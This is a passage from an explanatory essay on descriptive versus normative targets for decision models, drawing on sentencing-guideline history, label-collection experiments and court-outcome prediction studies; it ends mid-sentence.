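The experiment compares finished scores, so it cannot show which training label gave the AI its advantage. Its measure of success also depends on other employers' hiring decisions. If those employers share a prejudice against some group, members of that group will be less likely to have found work a year later, and a model trained on their careers would learn that prejudice.

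## Sentencing guidelines: past practice or stated principles

A prison sentence is harder to check against later events than a bail or hiring decision. When American lawmakers set up commissions to make sentencing more uniform, the commissions had two main sources of guidance, the sentences judges had already given and their own views about what sentences should be. They faced the choice between a descriptive and a normative target even though no machine learning was involved.

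The commissions wrote guidelines that recommend a sentence for each combination of crime and criminal record. A judge can depart from the recommendation in an unusual case but has to explain why.

### Minnesota draws a line

Minnesota was the first state to have a statewide commission independent of the legislature write its sentencing guidelines, according to Frase's *Sentencing Reform in Minnesota, Ten Years After*. The guidelines took effect in May 1980. Earlier guidelines elsewhere, mostly for single counties, had aimed to reproduce the sentences local judges already gave. The Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *Report to the Legislature* (1980) gives two reasons for not doing the same. First, judges across a whole state probably don't share a usual sentence for a crime, though those in a single county may. Second, judges are only part of the system. Prosecutors choose the charges,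 legislators define the crimes, and state and county governments pay for prisons and jails.

The commission still studied practice, as the law required. To see whom judges sent to prison, it collected records on 2,339 people convicted of felonies in one year. To see how long the parole board kept people there, it collected records on 847 people released from prison that year. Judges had given most weight to the offender's criminal record and then to the severity of the crime. Education, marital status and drug use had made no measurable difference. The commission was glad to leave these factors out because they are closely tied to race and income, and it could do so without changing practice much. The data left much of the variation in sentences unexplained.

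The commissioners ranked crimes by severity using their own judgment. Each received 104 cards, one per crime, divided into six decks for categories such as property crimes and drug crimes, and put each deck in order. The staff averaged these rankings. The commissioners then met to merge the decks. They argued over which of the six top cards was the most serious, then over which came next, until all 104 crimes were in a single order. They divided this list into ten levels.

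The commission used a grid with the severity of the crime on one side and criminal record on the other, and drew a line across it to separate prison from lesser punishments. For each cell of the grid, it looked at how often judges had sent people to prison, but it also considered the purpose of prison. If punishment should match what the offender deserves for the crime, a view known as "just deserts", the line should be nearly flat, because the crime matters far more than the record. If the purpose is to lock up likely reoffenders, the line should be steep. The commission chose a modified version of just deserts.

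The guidelines changed who was supposed to go to prison. Previously, most people who had committed serious crimes against others but had little or no record avoided state prison, while most minor property offenders with long records went there. The guidelines recommended roughly the opposite. The commission expected the share of prisoners held for crimes against people to rise from 58% to 74% within five years. But it kept sentence lengths close to past practice. If people in a cell of the grid had served four years on average, it aimed for a sentence of six years, because good behaviour could reduce the time served by a third.

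The old decisions had also differed by race. Among people with short records who had committed the most serious crimes, judges had imprisoned 67% of Black offenders and 52% of white offenders. Recommending prison for all of them would narrow the gap, mainly by imprisoning more white people. The commission also designed the guidelines to fit the state's 2,072 prison beds, and projected an average of 1,908 to 1,983 prisoners. These forecasts, made before any judge had used the guidelines, assumed that judges would depart from the recommendation about prison in 10% of cases and that prosecutors would not change how they charged people.

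### The federal commission starts from the average

Congress passed a law in 1984 creating a federal sentencing commission. *Structuring Sentencing Discretion* (Nagel, 1990), written by one of the commission's first members, lists the complaints that led to the law. Similar offenders got very different sentences, some sentences were too lenient, and the announced sentences misled the public because someone sentenced to twelve years served four. The law required the commission to start from average past sentences but did not bind it to them.

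The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Supplementary Report on the Initial Sentencing Guidelines and Policy Statements* (1987) describes how the commission found those averages. Court records covered nearly 100,000 convictions over two years but lacked important details, so the commission obtained fuller reports on about 10,500 people convicted in fiscal 1985 and estimated how long each would spend in prison. It then used a statistical model to estimate the typical term for a first offender convicted at trial, and how much each circumstance raised or lowered it. Few defendants fit this description, since most had a record or pleaded guilty. A first offender who robbed a bank of $5,000 could expect 37 to 46 months, and being armed added about 22 more. These estimates informed a scale of 43 levels, on which a rise of six levels roughly doubles the sentence.

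Stephen Breyer, a commissioner who later joined the Supreme Court, described the commission's use of past practice as a compromise. Some people wanted the commission to follow just deserts, and others wanted whatever punishments would best prevent crime. The just-deserts camp had no convincing way to rank crimes in detail. Breyer thought commissioners who tried would end up trading, with one getting heavy sentences for pollution and another for the crime he found most repugnant, and punishments would rise in every area. The crime-prevention camp had no data on how small changes in punishment affect crime. Both camps could accept the distinctions judges had drawn over many years.

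Minnesota's card-sorting exercise suggests that a group can rank crimes, and a limit on prison beds restrains the kind of trading that Breyer feared. But the federal commission had a wider range of crimes to rank. It pointed out that Minnesota's guidelines recommend departures for major economic and drug offences, categories that might cover most federal fraud and drug cases.

The federal commission expected its guidelines to differ somewhat from past practice. It meant to remove both very lenient and very harsh sentences by holding judges to a narrow range around the average. This reduces noise but does not correct any error that judges share.

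### Objections to the average

Robinson (1987) argued in *Dissenting View of Commissioner Paul H. Robinson* that the average of two sensible sentences can make no sense. He imagined a young addict who sells drugs to acquaintances to pay for his own habit. One judge gives him a long prison term to deter other sellers, and another gives him a very short one followed by treatment. Suppose the terms are 60 months and 6 months. The average, 33 months, is too short to deter others as the first judge intended and doesn't include the treatment the second judge ordered. An average can therefore be a sentence that no judge thought right, whereas a chess model that plays the most likely move plays one that some of the players it learned from would have chosen.

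Robinson also denied that the commission had followed past practice. About half of federal offenders had received punishments other than prison, but the commission's averages covered only those who went to prison. According to the commission's own figures, first offenders convicted at trial of embezzling $5,000 from a bank served 4 to 10 months if they went to prison. Only a third of them did, so the average for the whole group was 2 to 3 months. The commission's research director told Robinson that it had sometimes adjusted for offenders who did not go to prison, but Robinson could not establish when or how.

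Guidelines based on average past sentences also preserve old injustices. Embezzlers, fraudsters and tax evaders had received much lighter sentences than thieves who took similar sums, and adopting the averages would have made this favouritism a national rule. The federal commission noticed the difference and set essentially the same punishments for all of them. To do this, it needed a principle that did not come from the data, that similar thefts deserve similar punishment. Any unfairness that nobody thought to look for would have stayed in the guidelines.

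### Drug sentences and politics

The federal guidelines departed from past practice in several places. The commission raised sentences for murder, rape and aggravated assault because it thought the old ones were inadequate. The largest departure was in drug sentencing, and it began in Congress.

In 1986, while the commission was still at work, Congress rushed through the Anti-Drug Abuse Act after several widely reported tragedies, including the death of the basketball player Len Bias from an overdose. The act set minimum sentences of five and ten years for trafficking in specified weights of each drug. Someone who sold crack cocaine faced the same minimum as someone who sold 100 times as much powder cocaine.

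The U.S. Sentencing Commission tied its drug guideline to these weights instead of to past sentences. The act had only two thresholds for most drugs, but the commission built a table with 17 levels below, between and above them. In a 2004 review of its own system, the commission found no explanation for this extension in the documents of 1987. It also concluded that this decision had affected the federal prison population more profoundly than any other it had made. The guideline raised prison terms far above past practice, and in many cases above what the act required.

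Proportion may have been one reason, since a table with many steps avoids a huge jump in punishment for an extra gram. Michael Tonry, a critic of the commission, blamed politics, arguing that the commission treated the Justice Department and the toughest members of Congress as its main constituency. Elected legislators are entitled to set punishments, but anyone who prefers stated principles to past practice has to consider who will state them and in what political climate. The commission later reported that the harms of crack did not justify the 100-to-1 ratio and asked Congress to change it, but Congress had not done so by 2004.

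### What changed in the federal courts

The average time that federal offenders could expect to serve rose from 26 months in 1986 to 59 months in 1992. The share who received probation without any confinement fell from 29% in 1987 to 14% in 1991. These comparisons don't isolate the guidelines' effect, because Congress also abolished parole and added minimum sentences, and the mix of crimes changed. Breyer had cited a forecast that the guidelines would add no more than 5,000 prisoners to a population of 42,000 without the new drug and repeat-offender laws. The 2004 review found that the guidelines themselves had contributed substantially to the increase in severity.

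Comparing types of crime gives somewhat better evidence. The commission had based most guidelines on past average sentences and deliberately set others higher, and sentences became more severe for virtually all the crimes it or Congress had targeted. In a simulation, changes in drug sentencing accounted for three-quarters of the early growth in the prison population. But Congress had toughened the law for some of the same crimes, so the comparison doesn't fully separate Congress's influence from the commission's.

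The strongest evidence concerns differences between judges. Many federal courthouses, like New York's bail courts, assign cases to judges at random. The U.S. Sentencing Commission used this random assignment to study judges who had sentenced people both before and after the guidelines. These judges' general harshness or leniency accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences before the guidelines and 1.24% after. Judges also differ over particular crimes, with one harsher on drugs and another on fraud. These differences were three to five times as large and did not shrink among the same judges, although they did among most judges. Random assignment supports attributing differences within a period to the judges, but attributing the change between periods to the guidelines also requires assuming that nothing else made judges more alike.

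Some of the discretion moved to plea bargaining. An early study estimated that plea agreements got around the guidelines in 20–35% of cases, for instance through the choice of charges. By the early 2000s, judges were also sentencing below the recommended range in about 35% of cases, roughly half of them because the defendant had helped prosecutors.

The gap between the average sentences of Black offenders and others was small before the guidelines but widened afterward. The commission concluded that discrimination by judges could not explain this. A gap could arise even if every judge applied the same rule in the same way, because more than 80% of crack defendants were Black, and crack defendants received an average sentence of 115 months, compared with 77 for powder cocaine defendants.

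Minnesota and the federal system handled different crimes under different legislatures, and some of the largest federal increases came where the commission had abandoned past practice. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Minnesota chose the better method.

### How much weight a guideline deserves

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding federal guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they let judges increase punishment based on facts no jury had found. The guidelines then became advisory, and three cases in 2007 settled how much weight judges must give them. *Rita, Gall and Kimbrough* (Baron-Evans, 2008) explains those cases from the point of view of defence lawyers.

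*Rita* allows an appeals court, but not the trial judge, to presume that a sentence within the recommended range is reasonable. The Court reasoned that when the judge and the commission reach the same answer, that answer is probably reasonable. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the Court's reasoning suggests, because the judge has to calculate the recommended range before choosing a sentence.

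In *Gall*, the Court upheld probation for a man who had left a drug conspiracy and turned his life around. It told judges to give the guidelines serious consideration because they drew on a study of thousands of actual sentences, but added that "not all of the Guidelines are tied to this empirical evidence", giving drug offences as its example. In *Kimbrough*, it let a judge give a shorter sentence for crack partly because the 100-to-1 ratio itself treated people unfairly. The commission had not based that ratio on data or on the courts' experience. It had already lowered its crack guideline in 2007, and Congress cut the ratio to 18-to-1 in 2010, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Impact of the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010* (2015).

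The Court was treating past practice as evidence. Thousands of judges had seen the offenders and heard both sides, so a guideline that summarises their decisions deserves more respect than a number taken from a hurried statute. Baron-Evans argues that a guideline's influence will now depend on whether evidence supports it. But judges must still start from the recommended range whatever its origin, and even a well-documented average may be wrong if most judges made the same mistake.

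Practice is also poor evidence about a rule that judges must follow. Before the guidelines, features of the crime and the offender explained 30–40% of the variation in federal sentences. Afterwards, the guidelines' rules explained about 80%. A commission that averaged those later sentences would mostly have recovered its own recommendations. *Rita* describes a process in which judges explain why they disagree with a guideline and the commission revises it in response. Their disagreements can then provide new information, as the inconsistent choices of Cowgill's recruiters did.

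In 2017 the commission published a third report suggesting that racial disparity in sentencing had grown as judges gained discretion after *Booker*. Federal Defenders' *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018) rejects that analysis and warns against using it to bring back mandatory guidelines. The commission's reports examined correlations between race and sentence length, which alone cannot show that judges' new discretion caused the gap.

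## Dress codes and other rules: asking people for facts or for judgments

Sentencing guidelines split a decision into two steps. A judge finds the facts, such as the weight of the drugs in a drug case, and a table turns them into a recommended sentence. Some developers split decisions in software the same way. To enforce a dress code, they train a model to recognise short skirts and add a rule that an outfit with a short skirt breaks the code. Labels for short skirts are cheap and may already exist, whereas someone has to collect new judgments about whether outfits break a particular dress code.

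Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether asking people for facts leads to the same decisions as asking them for judgments. They found the fact-based method in systems that check clothing on construction sites, filter toxic comments and supervise online exams. They suspect it is standard practice, though few developers disclose how they got their labels.

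### Four rules and two questions

The researchers wrote four simple rules modelled on real ones and gathered 2,000 photographs or comments for each. An item broke a rule if it had any of three features. They recruited 3,373 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

One group supplied factual labels without seeing the rule. Its members said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation whenever someone answered yes to at least one. Another group supplied judgments. Its members read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group labelled each item, and nobody answered both versions for the same rule.

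Under all four rules, the factual labels produced more violations than the judgments did. In principle the results should match. If 12 out of 20 people call a skirt short, about 12 out of 20 should say that it breaks a rule against short skirts.

| Rule | Features that break it | Average difference, in points | Net excess of violations from factual labels, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dress code for an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | About 10 | Under 8 |
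| School meal policy | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 | 15–20 |
| Dog policy for an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | About 20 | 15–20 |
| Forum guidelines | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | About 10 | Under 8 |

The third column averages the size of the difference on each item, regardless of direction, while the fourth lets opposite differences cancel out. The fourth is better evidence because, with only 20 people in each group, two groups answering an identical question would often differ by several points on an item by chance, but those differences would not lean towards violations.

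Answers to the two questions were more likely to differ when people disagreed about the facts. Under the meal policy, the groups differed significantly on 38% of all items, and on 63% of items where at least a fifth of the factual labels disagreed. For forum comments, they differed significantly on only 3.5% of items, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence of a difference there is a small average shift.

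The researchers also picked items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present. A school that photographed its pupils on an ordinary day would find fewer borderline outfits and probably a smaller gap.

### What the models learned

For each rule, Balagopalan and colleagues trained one model on the factual labels and another on the judgments. They tested both on new items, using people's judgments as the right answers. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often predicted a violation where people had found none. They did especially badly on items that people disagreed about. The drop in accuracy was less certain for forum comments, where results varied a lot between training runs.

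The researchers found that switching from judgments to factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20–40% random noise to the labels or removing 50–95% of the training data. On the forum comments, a larger language model trained on factual labels improved accuracy by 2.1% over the smaller model trained on the same labels. Training the smaller model on judgments instead improved accuracy by 5.5%.

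The comparison with noise may even make the factual labels look better than they are. Collecting more labels averages out random errors, but the factual labels mostly err in the same direction, at least when judgments are the standard.

### Why judgments are more lenient

In *Study*, Zewe's article for MIT News, Balagopalan says the team did not explicitly test why the gap occurs. Part of it could arise because answering more questions gives people more chances to make a mistake. If people wrongly answer yes to 5% of questions through carelessness, someone who answers three questions about an item has a 14% chance of at least one mistaken yes, which the researchers' logic would turn into a violation. Someone who answers a single question about the rule has a 5% chance.

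Arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. But these people marked features as reasons for their judgments, and someone who has just found no violation has little need to mark any. In a smaller check, the researchers varied whether people judged the violation before or after assessing the features, and found no significant difference in the judgments.

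People who know a rule also know the setting, and may judge "high skin exposure" differently for an office than for an evening out. The researchers therefore gave a third group the factual questions along with the setting, such as an office or school for the clothes. This group's answers still differed from the judgments under all four rules. For meals and dogs, adding the setting made no significant difference to the factual answers. For forum comments, it raised the share of items with a significant difference between facts and judgments from about 4% to 10%.

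But knowing the setting is different from applying a rule in light of its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people about cases in which a rule's text and purpose conflict, and found that both influenced people's judgments. In one case, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noisy interruptions, and a blind man comes in with a well-trained guide dog. Explaining the ban's purpose would not change anyone's answer to "is there a dog?", but it can change their answer to "did he break the rule?".

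A rule's purpose can also count against someone, such as a customer who brings a badly behaved monkey. But Balagopalan and colleagues chose items that arguably had a forbidden feature, so there were more chances for the purpose to count in someone's favor than against them.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that people give the benefit of the doubt. A mistake about a fact only describes the world wrongly, while a mistaken finding of violation may harm someone. Let F be the cost of wrongly finding a violation and M the cost of missing a real one. A person who believes with probability p that the skirt is short expects a cost of (1 − p)F from reporting a violation and pM from staying silent. She should report one only if

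p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75. Someone who is 60% sure the skirt is short would then call it short but say the outfit is allowed.

This explanation fits the larger differences on disputed items, but it fits the differences between rules less well. The gap was larger for meals and dogs than for clothes and comments, even though there is a more obvious person to blame for clothes and comments. Features such as "high sugar content" may just be harder to judge from a photograph. Sympathy can also affect what people say about the rule itself. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* describes "excuse validation", in which people who recognise that someone broke a rule blamelessly claim that no rule was broken.

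Nunes and colleagues found that language models also weigh both a rule's text and its purpose, even in cases written after their training data ended. But a model may be stricter than people when it applies a rule directly. *The Culture Within* (2026) had two language models and three people decide whether other models' answers fitted a documented cultural norm. People accepted 59% of the answers and the models about 49%, and the models were stricter in roughly 86% of the disagreements. The sample was small, with about 15 disagreements for each model.

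### More correct or only more typical

Balagopalan and colleagues argue that people's judgments are the right standard for a system meant to automate those judgments. Their test assumes this standard, because it scores both models against judgments. One model was trained on judgments and the other on answers to a factual question. The result shows that the choice of question matters, but it can't show which answers were correct.

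Under a literal reading of each rule, an item with any forbidden feature is a violation, so someone who sees that a skirt is short but finds no violation has made a mistake. The experiment can't show how many people made this mistake, because different people answered the two questions. On another reading, the dress code doesn't specify how certain an enforcer must be, and people sensibly required more certainty before accusing anyone, as criminal courts do openly. The school could settle the matter by stating how much doubt should count in a pupil's favour.

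Balagopalan and colleagues consider it an open question whether a judge should settle the facts first and then apply the rule, or reach a judgment and then justify it. Juries don't usually report their factual findings before giving a verdict, and US Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of them writes the reasons. But common procedures can still be bad. A court that has to find the facts first may discover that its first impression was wrong.

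The judgments came from online workers with no training in the rules and no authority over them. Averaging their answers gives a typical judgment, which can differ from the standard it is supposed to apply. In negligence law, for example, common practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question, and economic accounts emphasise the cost of precautions. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes an experiment by Jaeger that asked ordinary people how negligent it was to omit a precaution. They rated the omission about 5 points worse on a 21-point scale when 90% of people took the precaution than when 10% did. Whether the precaution was cheap enough to be worth taking moved the ratings by only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The language models in the study also gave more weight to common practice. A model trained on such judgments would learn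 an error that people share, at least by the standard of legal doctrine.

None of this compares past decisions with judgments of what is correct. Balagopalan and colleagues call their factual labels "descriptive", but those labels don't record anything an institution did. A school's dress code could produce three kinds of label:

| Question | Kind of label |
|---|---|
| Is the skirt short? | Factual label |
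| Did the school send the pupil home? | Descriptive target |
| Does the outfit break the dress code? | Normative target |

A teacher who sends a pupil home has also made a judgment, knowing it will affect someone. The school's records may therefore contain the same leniency as the experimental judgments, along with any habit of treating some pupils more harshly than others. In the invented benefit claim, the officer and the reviewer agree on every fact, so factual labels would not show whether the hospital stay was a good reason.

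Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting new judgments under conditions designed to reduce bias, instead of reusing factual labels or old decisions. Their labels for 8,000 items cost about $24,000, including all three versions of the questions. Judgments from lawyers or trained officials would cost more. According to Zewe, the researchers want to find out whether these experts show the same gap, and whether a small number of judgments can correct a model trained on factual labels.

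### Personal beliefs and written guidelines

When people answer a question about a rule, some may report their own view while others try to apply someone else's definition. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that developers should decide which they want. Under their "descriptive" paradigm, people give their own beliefs, as in a survey, which suits a researcher studying what different groups find hateful. Under their "prescriptive" paradigm, everyone applies one belief, set out in a written guideline, which suits a company enforcing its content policy.

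Röttger and colleagues showed the difference with 200 Twitter posts and 60 people randomly divided into three groups of 20. The table gives the average agreement within each group and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
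| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines produced the agreement, and the more formal question made no difference by itself. People given only a short definition disagreed about as much as people giving personal opinions, and they disagreed about the same posts.

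Balagopalan and colleagues gave each judge one short rule, so the judges were closer to Röttger's second group than to the third. They presumably had to decide much of what counts as "short" or "aggressive" for themselves. A guideline that defined a short skirt by its length above the knee might narrow the gap between facts and judgments, but neither study tested this.

Disagreement also means different things in the two paradigms. When people report their own beliefs, they may disagree because their opinions differ or because someone was careless, and the labels don't show which. A majority vote then discards the minority's view. When people apply a guideline, a disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that the guideline needs more work. Disagreements between raters who choose between AI answers are also ambiguous if nobody tells the raters what standard to use.

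An error in the guideline becomes an error in almost every label, however well people agree. Röttger and colleagues think it helps that outsiders can at least read the guideline and object to it. They also warn that no guideline covers every case. Facebook's ran to 300 pages, and even legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of Röttger's paradigms as factual, because annotators in both report what a post is like, not whether it breaks a policy. The distinction is small when the guideline defines exactly what the policy forbids. It matters more if the word "violation" itself makes people cautious, as the dress-code results suggest it might.

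### Inferring a rule from behaviour

Many communities never write their rules down, so a newcomer has to work them out from what members do and what they punish. Hart's boy in church had this problem when he wondered which of his father's movements mattered. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same problem. Gillian Hadfield co-authored both this paper and the dress-code study.

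A small language model, the newcomer, discussed difficult exam questions with two other models, the insiders. The insiders followed an arbitrary rule, such as including a lightning symbol in every message. If the newcomer's message followed the rule too, they shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise they replied only "No response." The researchers used 48 such rules, chosen so that the models were unlikely to know them from training.

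A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten discussions rarely learned the rule, even when the researchers used a much stronger model. They then added a second step in which another model edited the newcomer's message, and tried four designs:

- Direct Edit makes the message resemble the transcripts of the insiders' discussions, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first describes the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit.
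- Contrastive compares the insiders' messages with those that got the newcomer refused, and looks for the difference.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each insider believes the rule to be, then combines the estimates.

All four helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, following the rule about 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit ranged from 6% to 63%, depending on which model did the editing.

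The researchers then gave individual insiders habits that nobody enforced, such as using a star or the invented word "velmish". They measured over-imitation as the share of interactions in which the newcomer copied any of these habits, whether or not it also followed the rule. The designs and models that followed the rule more often also copied habits more often. Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which use refusals or signs of enforcement, copied them somewhat less often.

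Wynn and colleagues found that models did not reliably copy less as their descriptions of the rule became more accurate, and could even over-imitate more. One description correctly required the lightning symbol, but it also turned habits into obligations by requiring the star, "velmish" and the word "side".

In Direct Edit, the researchers partly asked for copying by instructing the models to match the patterns in the transcripts. The failure is more telling in Contrastive, where they asked for the simplest rule that explained the refusals. Wynn and colleagues also made copying burdensome by limiting messages to 200 words and giving insiders habits such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying is burdensome, but the models mostly kept copying, and their accuracy and rule-following dropped steeply.

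In a different test, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly ignored such habits. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated cafés and shops with hidden rules about matters such as which door to use, and marked anyone who broke a rule with a red X. The researchers took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave everyone else an irrelevant habit. The model still followed six of the eight perfectly. But 43% of the rules that Claude Opus 5 stated after watching a community did not follow from the true rule. The models learned mostly from their own punishments and hardly at all from watching others behave correctly. Across all 50 rules, GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task without a violation 44% of the time when it had to infer the rule, and 91% when the researchers told it the rule.

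## Court judgments: predicting outcomes from case texts

Courts leave a fuller record of their behaviour than most communities do, because they publish many of their judgments, often with the facts and reasons. Researchers use these texts to train models for a task called legal judgment prediction. The input is a description of a case, and the label is descriptive because it records what the court decided. The score measures how well the model's predictions match the labels on cases it has not seen.

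The score is often F1 instead of plain accuracy. Suppose a model predicts that claimants will win 100 cases, and 60 of them do win, out of 120 real wins in the data. Its precision is 60% (60 of 100 predictions) and its recall is 50% (60 of 120 wins). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is about 55%. Macro-F1 averages this figure over all possible outcomes, so a model cannot score well by always predicting the most common one. Neither measure depends on whether the court was right.

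Early systems predicted outcomes from features of a case rather than directly from its text. *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) describes some that used legally relevant factors and reached 88% and 92% accuracy on American trade-secret cases. Another used only details such as the type of case and the court it came from, and correctly predicted 70% of US Supreme Court decisions. In 2016, Aletras and colleagues trained a model on the text of European Court of Human Rights judgments to predict whether the court would find that a state had violated a particular article of the human rights convention. Models of this kind are about 75–80% accurate. Larger collections of case texts followed, including China's CAIL2018 and the Indian Legal Documents Corpus.

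### Facts written after the decision

Aletras and colleagues gave their model parts of the court's judgments. Judges write these after reaching a decision and may select and describe the facts to support it. Masha Medvedeva and colleagues argued that many systems therefore identify an outcome that the text already contains. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) cites a review by Medvedeva and McBride, which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions did so, and that those 12 reported much lower accuracy. *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?* (Medvedeva, 2025) finds the same flaw in newer models that also explain their predictions.

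The obvious remedy for hindsight is to use documents written before the judgment, but courts rarely release these in bulk. When Medvedeva and colleagues used such documents for the European court in 2021, performance fell. Early filings may lack facts that the court later relied on, so the fall does not measure the effect of hindsight alone.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, looked for signs in the text that it was written with the outcome already known. They took 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes over matters such as dismissal and unpaid wages. For each claim, language models used the judgment to write a short label, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts in about 80 words. They were told to leave the outcome out of the summary. Prediction models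 then read the label and summary and predicted a win, a loss or some other result. The best one, which used three-word phrases, had a macro-F1 of 62.3%. Two specialists in employment law who read the same summaries scored about 51%.

The specialists also marked 26% of the test claims as containing a hint of the outcome, and most of the models did better on those claims. To find out how much such hints mattered, the researchers had a language model review the 5,000 phrases that the best model used. The language model flagged 200 as revealing, such as "respondents failed to". The researchers then removed different sets of phrases.

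| Phrases available in training | Phrases available in testing | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.3% |
| All 5,000 | All except the 200 flagged | 60.9% |
| All except the 200 flagged | All except the 200 flagged | 61.6% |
| Only the 200 flagged | Only the 200 flagged | 56.1% |

The flagged phrases alone are almost enough to predict the outcome, but the model predicts nearly as well without them. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use such hints when they are available but can also extract a genuine legal signal without them.

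The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The flags were imprecise. On a sample of 30 phrases, the language model agreed with a law professor only 53% of the time. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", appears to be just the name of a common claim over withheld wages, which both sides would know from the start. Some of the 56.1% may come from legitimate information, and some of the 61.6% from unflagged hints. A model could also score fairly well by learning which kinds of claim usually succeed, without learning what the law requires for them.

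### Forecasts from cases still in progress

Lera and colleagues designed their study of American civil cases to avoid hindsight. Their model used only documents filed before the outcome, and they tested it on cases that began later than those it was trained on. It was 61% accurate, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement, the most common outcome in the test cases.

The five most useful inputs all recorded how often plaintiffs had won the earlier cases most similar to the current one. This resembles a lawyer's reasoning from precedent, except that the model uses only how often the earlier plaintiffs won, not why. Comparing the case with similar ones also added little overall. A simpler model was right 58% of the time using information such as the area of law, the types of party and the stage of the case, without the text, the similar cases or the identity of the judge and law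 firms.

Many of the labels do not record a judge's view of the law. A third of the cases ended in settlement, and if the court file recorded a settlement only as a dismissal, the researchers had to count it as a loss for the plaintiff. Lera and colleagues also suggest that many of the clearest cases end without a real contest, for example because the defendant never responds. Much of state courts' work is routine claims, often brought by companies against people without lawyers. When the model confidently predicts that the plaintiff will win, it may therefore be predicting that nobody will defend the case. That prediction is useful to the company's lawyer, but a court that used the same model to decide contested cases could count other defendants' failure to respond against a defendant who did.

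The model assigned a probability above 90% to a win or a loss for only about one document in twenty. Among cases of similar length, its forecasts did not become more certain as a case went on. Some cases may be hard to predict because the law does not settle them, and others because the important evidence never reached the public file, but the data do not show which explanation applies.

### Models of individual judges

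In the American data, judges' past records added little to the forecasts. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) found that the judge mattered much more in French appeals over where children should live after their parents separate. The French civil code lists factors a judge may consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, without setting their weights. Zambrano chose this area because it gives judges so much freedom.

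The data contain 18,937 rulings from 2007 to 2017, one for each child. About 67% placed the child with the mother, 22% with the father and 10% with both parents in turn. A language model extracted facts from the text of each decision, and standard methods then predicted the ruling from these facts. Zambrano trained some models on a single judge's rulings and others on the pooled rulings of many judges. The best single-judge models reached an F1 of 92.85%, while the pooled model reached 82.63% with 20 to 100 times as many examples, but the single-judge models did not work well for other judges.

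Zambrano interprets this as support for legal realism, the view that decisions depend on the judge as well as the rules. If judges applied the code in the same way, the pooled model should have done at least as well, since it had far more examples. But the comparison may overstate the differences between judges. The 92.85% figure is for the most predictable judges. Fathers won 15% of rulings in Pau and 30% in Agen, which could reflect differences between local families as well as between judges. And because the facts came from written decisions, a model may partly have learned how a judge describes a case she has already decided. New York's random assignment of bail cases allowed a cleaner comparison between judges.

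Both studies can be right. A judge's habits can affect outcomes more when the law gives little guidance and the judge must rule, as in the custody appeals, than when many cases settle or go undefended. Where habits matter, a model trained on all the judges' rulings together blends them. A court that adopted this model would treat families more consistently, but the rulings don't show which judge's approach to custody was best.

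### An invented benefit with known conditions

When a model of a real court scores well, nobody can be sure that it has learned the rule, because nobody has a complete statement of the rule the judges applied. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, avoided this difficulty by inventing a benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

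- be at least 60 (for a woman) or 65 (for a man)
- have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years
- be married to the patient
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient was staying there, or beyond that distance if the patient was an out-patient

Bench-Capon trained three small neural networks on 2,400 computer-generated cases, half of them eligible. Each case included 12 relevant details and 52 irrelevant ones. The computer labelled every case correctly, so the outcomes in the data were the ones the rule required, and officials' mistakes could not explain any failure to learn it. The networks decided about 99% of new cases correctly.

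He then took claimants who met every other condition and varied only their age and sex. Two of the networks awarded the benefit at almost any age, and the third set the age limit far too low. All three ignored the distance condition.

Bench-Capon's explanation is arithmetical. The program designed 200 of the 1,200 ineligible cases to fail each condition, and filled in the other details at random. Most ineligible claimants therefore failed several conditions at once. Suppose that a random claimant fails any given condition half the time, and that a network checks k conditions and assumes the rest are met. The number of ineligible claimants it wrongly accepts is

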